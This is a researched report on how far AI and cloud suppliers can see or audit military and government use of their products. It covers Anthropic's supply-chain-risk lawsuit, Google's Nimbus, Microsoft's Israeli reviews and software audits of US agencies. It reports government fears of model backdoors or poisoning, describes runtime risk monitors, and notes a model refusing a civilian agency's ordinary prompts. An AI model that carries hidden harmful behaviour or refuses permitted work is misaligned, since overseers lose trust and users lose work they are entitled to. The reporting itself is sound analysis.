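Working closely with the customer also has an advantage, because officers will tell a helpful engineer about next month's plans over lunch but would probably only answer a formal inspector's questions. The engineer also knows which logs exist and what a normal day's traffic looks like. A developer could use this knowledge and still keep customer support separate from review by having engineers pass concerns to a cleared reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the customer. OpenAI's distinction between engineers who help the government and safety researchers in the loop could work this way, if the researchers are approved for the same programs and report to someone outside the government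 sales team.

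## What Anthropic could see, according to the record of its lawsuit

The best public evidence of what an AI developer can see on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk. To justify the designation, the Department of Defense argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, so the court had to consider what access Anthropic had to Claude once the military was using it. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely ruled for Anthropic. She found that the company couldn't read the military's prompts, alter or shut down a deployed model, or directly see how the Department used it.

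### Ramasamy's declaration

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts. Most of the facts about access come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. According to AIChief, he joined the company in 2025 after six years at AWS, where he oversaw AI deployments for government clients, including some in classified environments. At Anthropic he set up the team that puts Claude into national security systems.

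Since March 2025 the Department had been using Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security customers, on other companies' platforms. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic's role in a deployment was to deliver the model to the Department or a prime contractor. The Department and the cloud providers then tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks before approving it for use. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests, but it responded to the Department's feedback and requests.

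A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't patch it. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department tests and installs when it chooses. Anthropic can therefore shape how Claude behaves only before the military starts using it. After that, Anthropic doesn't even find out which requests Claude refuses.

A developer can still learn a little from complaints. In 2025 a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned what the agency was trying to do because it heard about the refusals, and it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

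### Risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a more limited monitor, which recorded risk scores for prompts but couldn't block a request or affect the model's answer. A reviewer could use such scores to pick out suspicious prompts, but Lin found that Anthropic, which wrote the usage limits, had no access to them.

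Lin didn't say who could read the scores or whether anyone did. Presumably the Department or the contractor running the platform could. She also didn't describe what the monitor counted as risky. If it looked for attempts to trick the model, a high score would have little to do with surveillance of Americans. If it was based on Anthropic's limits, the company could have used even a monthly count of high scores to judge whether it had something to ask about. The government might have classified that count too.

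The lack of access went beyond this one monitor. In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed that April in a parallel case, the company's lawyers quoted a statement that Anthropic "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform. (Probes are tools that read a model's internal activity.)

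### Limits that existed only in the contract

Lin called the usage policy for Department work "a purely contractual limit". By January 2026 the policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

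According to Anthropic, Amodei told the Department during the negotiations that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. His statement is limited evidence that they hadn't, because Anthropic couldn't see the operations and he could have known only what the Department or a partner chose to tell him. For the same reason, the company couldn't know whether anyone had ignored the limits. Neither side gave the court an example of a forbidden use, but this is little evidence that none occurred, since Anthropic had a reason to look for examples but no access.

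Anthropic also worried that someone using Claude for surveillance might accidentally breach its limits by "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A user who doesn't notice this can't report it, so somebody else would have to find it in the logs. Neither Lin's account of the negotiations nor Anthropic's includes a request by the company to see those logs. If inspection never came up, Anthropic was willing to lose its defense contract over limits it couldn't check. But the two sides exchanged draft language about the limits for three months, and inspection may have come up in an email that neither account mentions.

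### Anthropic's cleared employees

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance the whole time. It also told the appeals court that it held personnel clearances, so at least some of its employees could work with classified information. The brief doesn't give the number of cleared employees or describe what they had seen, and Lin's order doesn't discuss them.

The government had raised the possibility that "cleared Anthropic engineers" could have access to a deployed model, apparently in a declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company. In the brief, Anthropic's lawyers didn't deny this, but replied that only the Department could give the engineers access and that the engineers would be there solely to do the Department's work under its oversight.

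When Anthropic said it had no access, it seems to have meant that it couldn't get in on its own. An engineer the Department let in to fix a fault might well have seen some prompts, which would fit thezvi's claim that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Secrecy rules could still have barred those engineers from telling the company's leaders what they saw.

### The claims about backdoors and an approval role

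The government based its formal case for the designation on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the decision on social media. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He argued that the Department would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

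Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this, and the government's account kept changing. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By summary judgment, the government told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It said it feared that Anthropic might poison a future model by building in harmful behavior before delivery.

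That fear has some basis, since tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier of AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than other suppliers'. Lin also pointed out that the Department tests each new model and decides when to install it. The Department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and didn't claim to have found any.

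In the parallel case, though, Anthropic was still answering a declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could affect its models after delivery. So the government may not have abandoned the argument elsewhere, even though it stopped defending it in front of Lin.

Michael's memorandum also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced the accusation to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, he said, Anthropic's leaders stated that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denied asking for an approval role and said it had proposed contract language giving up any veto over operations. Lin described the real-time call as part of an offer to permit exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

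Both sides may have described the same offer honestly. Anthropic could have meant it as flexibility, while an officer who had to phone a company in the middle of an operation would reasonably see that as asking for approval. Michael had good grounds to dislike the arrangement, because the company might refuse or not answer in time. The arrangement also wouldn't have worked well as a check on use, because Anthropic would have heard about the exceptions the Department asked for, but an officer who meant to ignore the limits wouldn't have called.

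### The question about a military operation

Michael's last charge was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, even though the company's contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted that use. He wrote that this had worsened the company's hostile posture.

The court record contains little about the incident. In his March 17 declaration, Michael attributed the questioning to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the Department with software for supporting operations. According to Lin, the government's formal record didn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, had moral or legal objections, or was concerned about something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that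 Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government didn't dispute this.

Journalists reported that the executive had asked Palantir about the raid in Venezuela, but Lin named neither the operation nor the software company. The two accounts are consistent and very probably describe the same incident, though the court made no such finding. It also didn't decide whether Anthropic's denial to Fortune was accurate. Lin put the word "questioned" in quotation marks and rejected the conclusion the government drew from it.

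The government gave the remark more weight with each use. Someone told the Department about a conversation between two of its suppliers. Michael then cited the conversation in a memorandum on national security risk as the final sign of a hostile attitude. In court, government lawyers listed it among the reasons the Department had lost trust in Anthropic, and argued that a company the Department couldn't trust might sabotage the Department's systems. The government never showed what the executive wanted to know.

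Lin saw no reason to infer future sabotage from a question that led to no further action. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions" or insists on particular contract terms. Anthropic's lawyers argued in their brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms to stay inside its systems. The Department's conduct also makes the charge of hostility hard to believe. On March 4, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

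If a contract doesn't explicitly allow a developer to ask its partners how its model is used, the customer can treat the question as interference. An executive at another AI company who reads Michael's memorandum might reasonably decide not to ask.

### Amodei and the strike in Iran

Amodei has said that he did not know whether Claude was used in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. His statement isn't among the evidence Lin discussed, but it fits what she found. The military was using Anthropic's products during its March operations in Iran, so Claude could plausibly have helped choose or study targets, but that is far from evidence that it was used in this strike.

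His statement doesn't establish that nobody at Anthropic knew. A cleared engineer supporting the relevant command might have known and been forbidden to tell him. As chief executive, he also has an obvious interest in not being connected to the deaths of children, but the court record gives independent grounds for believing him.

The usage limits might not have helped Anthropic find out, either. If Claude had summarized intelligence about a building and an officer had then ordered the strike, that use would probably not have counted as lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic's policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. So even a right to investigate suspected breaches might not have covered the strike, and Amodei would have needed a broader right to ask how the military was using the model.

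### Weighing the court record

Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that it could see and do very little, because a company with no access to a system can hardly sabotage it. Most of the evidence on this point comes from one of its own executives, and there was no trial at which government lawyers could cross-examine him.

Even so, Ramasamy's account is probably accurate on the main points. The Department controlled the systems and could have checked who had accounts on them. It also had a strong reason to contradict him, because the laws behind the two designations cover suppliers that might spy on a system as well as those that might disrupt it. Proof that Anthropic could read classified prompts would have greatly helped the government. Lin noted that the government instead relied on Ramasamy's declaration to describe how the Department tests models.

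There is less evidence about what Anthropic could learn indirectly. Lin found that the company had no "direct visibility" into the Department's use, which doesn't rule out its learning from what partners mentioned in technical meetings or what engineers noticed during repairs. Neither side had much reason to explore this, because Anthropic wanted to look uninvolved and the government was arguing about control of the model.

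The findings also cover only one company's deployment through partners. The negotiations that broke down concerned a different deployment, on the Department's own GenAI.mil platform, where Anthropic might have had more access or less. OpenAI says that it runs its own safeguards on classified networks and has cleared staff involved, so it may be able to see considerably more than Anthropic could. Ramasamy's declaration is good evidence that a developer can supply a model for classified work, hold a Top Secret clearance and still be unable to read any prompts, but it doesn't show how common this is.

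The lawsuit may also discourage developers from asking for more access. Anthropic's lack of access was its best answer to the charge that it might interfere with military operations. A company with the right to read logs could still argue that reading them doesn't let it change the model, but its case would be more complicated, and judges might be less sympathetic. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer that it's safer not to know how the military uses its model.

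### The D.C. Circuit case

The Department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin's ruling covered only one of them. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

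The court wanted to know about Anthropic's access to Claude. Anthropic wrote that the judges had directed both sides to address how Claude operates once the Department has deployed it. But at the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges seemed more concerned about the model's behavior than about Anthropic's access to it. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An unpredictable model could be a risk to the military even if its developer had no access to it.

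On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. That conclusion isn't in itself a finding that Anthropic could see or alter a deployed model, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lin's findings about access. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

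The two rulings leave developers with conflicting guidance about asking questions. Lin held that probing questions and stubborn bargaining don't make a supplier an adversary. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the later decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, represents companies that sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow definition. But a developer considering pressing the Department for inspection rights would still have to take the D.C. Circuit's ruling seriously, because it left a designation in force against a company that had refused the Department's terms.

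On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit panel ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August decision.

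## Two Israeli cases involving Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's lawsuit revealed little about its cleared employees, but more is known about Google's and Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. Both companies had employees in Israel who were close to a defense customer, and leaked documents, press investigations and Microsoft's own reports describe what headquarters could learn. Both cases mainly concern cloud computing (rented storage and processing power), although both companies also sold AI services. A cloud provider usually runs the servers itself, so it starts out able to see more than a developer whose model runs on someone else's classified network.

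### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and AWS a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to build data centers in the country and supply cloud services to public bodies, including the defense ministry. Google knew before the award that it would see little of what Israel did with the services. Its staff had assessed the risks in a confidential report in January 2021, three months before the company won. In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* described that report and another written after the award.

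According to the first report, Google's staff expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. They noted that Google could not restrict which services or information the government, including the defense ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that didn't break the law applying to them, which in practice meant Israeli law.

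The staff recommended getting further assurances against human rights abuses, but it is unclear whether Google ever got them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, wanted the company to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google expected the Israeli data center to bring in as much as $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, and by 2022 it was offering its full set of AI tools to Israeli state customers, including the defense ministry.

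Google says publicly that ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that Nimbus isn't directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* compared these statements with a 63-page contract overview that Israel had published. According to the overview, only an "adjusted" version of the terms of service applies, and the government may use anything in the supplier's catalog. Israel's finance ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential. Google declined to discuss them and said that nothing had changed.

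Google may well be right that Israel accepted the acceptable use policy, but in the second internal report, staff treated that policy mainly as a rule against hosting things like sexual imagery and computer viruses, and thought a government was unlikely to break it. They also wrote that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would have to be resolved in the customer's favor. An employee who watched the military at work would therefore have had trouble identifying a violation.

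The statement about classified workloads can also be true even if Nimbus serves the military. According to the internal reports, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defense ministry and Shin Bet, and a separate contract code-named Natrolite covers classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite, and the leaked documents don't show whether Google has anything to do with a classified Israeli system or what it could see on one.

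### The Classified Team

Both internal reports describe a Classified Team inside Google, made up of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team would receive information from Israel that "cannot be shared with" Google, train with government security agencies, and join drills built around specific threats. Google's staff wrote that the company's cloud business did not provide such an arrangement to any other country.

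An American engineer can at least ask an official to give her manager access, whereas Google planned from the start to employ people who would have information that the company could not have.

It is less clear what the team would know. The drills suggest that its job was to protect the data centers from attack. In that case its members would mostly hear about threats to Israel, and might know no more than their managers about what the military did with its rented servers. The reports also describe a plan, so they don't show how many people joined the team, what they heard, or whether any of them worried about how a customer was using the cloud. They are good evidence that a company can have cleared employees alongside a defense customer and still be unable to count on them for information.

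Nimbus reportedly requires Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so. According to leaked finance ministry documents cited in a Guardian investigation, *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the company must send Israel a payment within 24 hours, in an amount that matches the foreign country's telephone dialing code. Google and Amazon denied evading legal orders, and neither answered whether it had ever used the code. The terms that journalists have described do not require Israel to tell the companies about a forbidden use.

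### A support request about aerial video

A customer asking for technical support may tell a supplier more than any contract requires. In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud support staff to help make Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Gemini sometimes failed to analyze the video properly. Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the customer later said that the problem had resolved itself.

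*Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports these details from documents that a former employee attached to a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the complaint, the customer worked for an Israeli military contractor, and a Google employee assigned to the military's account received a copy of the request. If so, several people at Google had read a fairly specific description of a military use.

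The former employee's complaint alleges that the help from Google's staff contradicted two of the company's principles at the time, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google replied that its staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. It said the account spent less than a couple hundred dollars a month on AI products, which made any meaningful use "impossible".

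"Impossible" seems too strong. The Washington Post noted that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes, then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 pays for about 22 hours of footage. Gemini's prices may differ, but 22 hours would be enough for a serious trial. Still, the low spending makes a large operation unlikely, and the complaint cites no specific evidence for its claim that the work related to Gaza.

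The former employee filed the complaint in August 2025, 13 months after the request. By then Google had removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, so a support worker who got the same request today would have less reason to tell anyone.

### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft did not win a share of Nimbus and dealt with the Israeli defense ministry on standard commercial terms. It sold the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services, and AI services such as translation. After employees complained and the press reported that the military was using Azure and AI to target civilians in Gaza, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further.

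Microsoft (2025) announced the result on May 15. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

In the same statement, the company admitted that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These gaps don't explain what the review missed, because the recordings The Guardian described three months later were reportedly on Azure itself, in European data centers.

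### The Guardian's report and the second review

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) summarizes the findings. The unit had a segregated area in Azure, and its system recorded millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

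Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data held in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of speech at ordinary telephone quality. A total this large would have justified asking the customer what it was storing, though the contents can't be determined from the total alone.

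Nine days after the article, Microsoft said The Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations" and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the first results to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). He wrote that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened anything the ministry stored, because Microsoft promises its customers not to do so in this type of investigation.

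The records supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services used by one unit, but kept its other Israeli work, such as cybersecurity. Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording was more cautious, and Microsoft could hardly have confirmed the recordings' contents without opening the files.

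Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access. This must be true of information about how officers used the calls. But Microsoft's own records contained evidence of the storage, and the first review might have found it if anyone had known to look at the unit the journalists identified.

An AI developer could try the same method. If a customer pays by use, the bills may show that one office's traffic has suddenly grown tenfold, without revealing any prompts. The method works less well when the customer buys through a prime contractor, which may send the developer a single total for all its users.

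### Doubts about employees in Israel

Employees in Israel may have known more about Unit 8200's work than they told the first reviewers. The Guardian also first reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation. According to Arab News's summary, Microsoft's clean result in May was understood to rest on assurances from staff in Israel. Senior executives in the United States had since begun to doubt those assurances, and worried that staff might have hidden key details about Unit 8200's use of Azure. The Decoder, also citing The Guardian, reports that the investigation examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military.

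A second newspaper, Globes, later reported similar doubts. Its May 2026 article *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a Microsoft team had traveled to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defense ministry. The team summoned the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Haimovich then left the company, as did several managers in the Israeli governance department, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Globes relied mostly on unnamed sources. Microsoft declined to comment on the story beyond its announcement that Haimovich was leaving after four years. Microsoft does not appear to have published a finding against him or anyone else.

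*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, states as fact that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That could be right, but the public evidence supports only the claim that executives had doubts, not that any particular employee concealed something.

Employees may also have stayed silent for reasons other than loyalty to the military. An employee with an Israeli clearance may have been legally barred from describing the unit's work to headquarters, and others may have known only that a customer wanted more storage. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, gives some support to the idea that clearances played a part. In it, the company says it is reviewing how it oversees security clearances in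 some countries outside the United States, so that employees understand how to handle those requirements in their work. The passage does not name Israel, but the review would be an odd choice if clearances had caused no difficulty.

The right remedy depends on the reason. New managers may help if the old ones put the customer first, but not if the law forbids them to speak. A supervisor in France without an Israeli clearance might learn even less than a local one. Staff at American developers may also have divided loyalties, because these companies look for engineers who already hold clearances. Many of those engineers earned their clearances in government or military work and may sympathize with the customer.

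In the same report, Microsoft also said it had opened a channel for employees to raise concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish. It is also strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported. Anonymity protects employees from the company, but the channel can't authorize them to reveal a government's secrets.

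### The four steps in each case

Microsoft could see enough in its bills and correspondence to act, and its ban on mass surveillance of civilians was clear enough to apply. The third step, reporting, seems to have failed. Either people in Israel did not pass on what they knew, or it never reached anyone who understood its importance. Executives instead learned of it from journalists who had intelligence sources and leaked files. A developer can't count on journalists to do this, least of all with a compartmented American program that only a few people know about.

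Google's position is weaker at every step, at least on paper. It expected to see little, had few rules for judging a use, and planned a cleared team that could not share what it heard. In 2025 the board of its parent company, Alphabet, also recommended that shareholders reject an independent audit of how the company checks for harmful military and surveillance uses by customers, arguing that existing oversight was enough.

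Google's employees have protested against Nimbus for years, but protesters may know no more than the public about how the military uses it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was working on electricity networks when she began to campaign against the contract. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. The change may make it easier for former employees to speak about what they saw, but it wouldn't release a member of the Classified Team from a duty of secrecy to Israel.

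Even a full report from the team might have changed nothing, because the contract reportedly blocks the fourth step. According to Davies and Abraham, it bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access even if they find that Israel has broken their terms of service, and the companies would face financial penalties and legal action for doing so. Israeli officials wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or activists pressed the companies to withdraw. Google's staff noted in the second internal report that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years. Google's reported terms with the Pentagon deny the company a veto over lawful operations, but nothing public suggests that they also forbid it to withdraw.

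Anthropic's lawsuit gave developers a reason to prefer not knowing how a military uses their products. Lawyers who discussed Nimbus with The Intercept thought ignorance was also risky. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights argued that a company is more likely to be held liable if it does nothing as the risk of misuse grows. His argument remains largely untested because courts have rarely considered whether supplying software to a military makes the supplier complicit in its acts.

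Microsoft was able to end its own part in the surveillance but probably did not stop it. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to AWS, and the data appeared to leave the Netherlands soon after the newspaper published its story. Amazon said it has no visibility into its customers' workloads. If the move went ahead, the recordings passed to a supplier that, unlike Microsoft, had reportedly agreed not to cut the unit off.

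The cutoff may also have had an unintended effect on an American prosecution. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reported that the restrictions were complicating the case against Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of joining the 2023 attacks on Israel. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors are using against him.

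The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported that both sides want to continue on a smaller scale, because defense units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Microsoft would then mainly supply simple products such as desktop software, and it has said that it can't see what customers do with software on their own machines.

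## How software vendors have audited the US government

Commercial software vendors sometimes audit US agencies to check whether they have installed more copies than they paid for. Disputes between vendors and agencies are the best evidence of how well a supplier's right to audit the US government works in practice.

### Audit clauses in federal contracts

In most federal contracts, the government inspects the vendor. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, has its own clause for auditing contractors. Under GSA's acquisition manual, officials can narrow the clause to a particular subject, such as a contractor's handling of government property, but only if the agency's lawyers and inspector general agree.

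A vendor's right to audit an agency usually comes from the vendor's own software license. When an agency buys through GSA, a standard clause, 552.212-4, changes that license. GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) leaves the audit right in place but makes the vendor pay for the audit. If the vendor finds extra copies, it can send the agency a bill. If the agency disputes the bill, it owes nothing until the dispute is over. A rule in the Federal Register (2018) made clear that these terms override the vendor's license wherever the two conflict.

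The clause refers to audits of "the end user's compliance with this agreement", which could cover limits on use as well as the number of copies. An AI developer selling through GSA could put a review of prompt logs in its license without this clause striking it out. But the clause doesn't oblige the agency to keep the logs or give the auditor a security clearance, and the only consequence it mentions is a bill. It also requires both sides to agree to any later change that affects the government's rights, so if a developer tightened its usage policy after the sale, the new limits wouldn't bind the agency unless the agency agreed.

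GSA's manual still contained this text in January 2026. The government has been rewriting its procurement rules and may have replaced the clause since then. Contracts that the Department of Defense signs directly with a developer don't normally include GSA's clause. In a notice on govinfo, the Environmental Protection Agency complained that the general federal clause for commercial purchases left it unclear whether a supplier's terms or the government's would prevail. This may give a developer more room to negotiate but less certainty about what it has won.

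### Bitmanagement and the Navy

Bitmanagement, a small German company, makes BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional models. The US Navy wanted it for a virtual tour of its bases. Between 2006 and 2012, the Navy bought 119 licenses through a reseller for $36,480.

Bitmanagement normally made each user of BS Contact Geo contact the company for a key that worked on one computer. The Navy couldn't approve this on its secure internal network, so Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine and gave up its usual way of tracking the software. In 2011 it offered the Navy three other tracking methods. The Navy chose to count users with Flexera, a tracking program it already ran on its own servers. Flexera records when someone opens or closes a program, and it blocks new users once as many people are using the program as there are licenses. The Navy could then install BS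 Contact Geo everywhere but pay only for the number of people using it at once.

The Navy openly installed the program across its network, starting in July 2013 and eventually reaching more than 429,000 computers. An official had told Bitmanagement that the program would go to "all 350,000+" machines, and the company's replies to such updates were generally encouraging. But each copy included a desktop program and a browser plugin, and Flexera never monitored the plugin. The Navy bought no more licenses, and Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

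The Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government, ruled for the Navy because Bitmanagement's conduct had given the Navy permission to make the copies. On appeal, the Federal Circuit agreed in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) that the Navy had permission, but held that the permission depended on using Flexera. The Navy had therefore infringed Bitmanagement's copyright.

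The government had argued that its duty to monitor was only a covenant, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fed. Circ. Ruling Establishes Framework for Gov't IP Disputes* (2021). A customer that breaks a covenant, or promise, is liable for breach of contract, but one that copies software without meeting a condition has no license for the copies. Bitmanagement had sued only for infringement, so it would have lost if the duty were a covenant. Courts usually presume that a license term is a covenant, but the judges made an exception because Bitmanagement would have had no reason to allow unlimited free copying unless someone counted the users.

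The Navy also blamed Bitmanagement for supplying software that Flexera couldn't track properly. The judges replied that only the Navy could check whether the tracking worked, and that if it could never work, the Navy could not lawfully have made the copies. This reply is probably the most useful part of the ruling for an AI developer, whose safeguards on a classified network also depend on the customer to keep them running. But the judges called the circumstances rare, so a developer that wants monitoring to be a condition of its license should write that into the contract.

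Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court awarded $154,400, less than 0.2 percent of the request, plus compensation for delay. It reached the amount by deciding that the two sides would have agreed in 2013 on 597 more single-user licenses at $200 each and 100 shared ones at $350 each. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025).

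The Navy had produced usage logs for only two of the three years in question. The logs covered only the virtual tour, and the Navy admitted that it hadn't tracked other uses. For the missing year, the trial court used the figure from the busiest year on record, 224 users, which was generous to Bitmanagement. The court added nothing for other uses, because witnesses knew of no demand for them and the company hadn't looked further.

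### 4DD and the deleted copies

4DD Holdings relied on the Department of Defense to count its own installations of 4DD's software, then tried to verify the count. In 2013 the Department licensed TETRA, which combines medical records from separate databases. The license covered 64 processor cores (a core is one processing unit in a computer) and allowed one backup copy. TETRA could report each new installation to 4DD, but the Department made the company disable this feature because it posed a risk to secure networks. Winston & Strawn's *Enforceability of EULAs in Government Contracts* explains that the government reports its own use when network security rules out such tools.

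A Department contractor then copied TETRA repeatedly while testing it. In August 2014, 4DD told the Department that it seemed to be using 68 more cores than its license allowed. The official responsible for the license wrote to a colleague, "I should have been paying attention." The Department agreed to a true-up, in which the two sides reconcile the number of copies in use with the number paid for.

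Meanwhile, the project's chief engineer ordered staff to delete copies from a government test center, and nobody told 4DD. His order gave "a license issue" as the reason, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA* (2019). The Department then reported that the center was using 64 cores, because that was the number it had paid for. The official who had admitted not paying attention later testified that she had "no idea" of the real figure.

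In March 2015 the Department paid about $1.7 million in a true-up for 168 extra cores. After a trial, the court found that the true excess was 290,334, more than 1,700 times as many. Much of the copying came from backups and cloned machines that the contractor made during development, so the total doesn't imply that huge numbers of people were using TETRA. The government argued that 4DD had given up any further claim by accepting a release as part of the deal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Thank you . . . for trusting us!* (2022). The court let the case continue, but a vendor would be wise not to sign a release based on the customer's own count.

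More evidence disappeared after 4DD sued in August 2015. Contractors shredded the test center's hard drives a month later, and the Department was still erasing project laptops in 2017. The judge attributed the shredding to negligence, but he found that the Department had deleted the copies during the true-up to keep the information from 4DD. He drew a similar conclusion about the laptops. He presumed that the lost copies and laptop files would have hurt the government's case, and the government had to pay about $1.1 million in sanctions.

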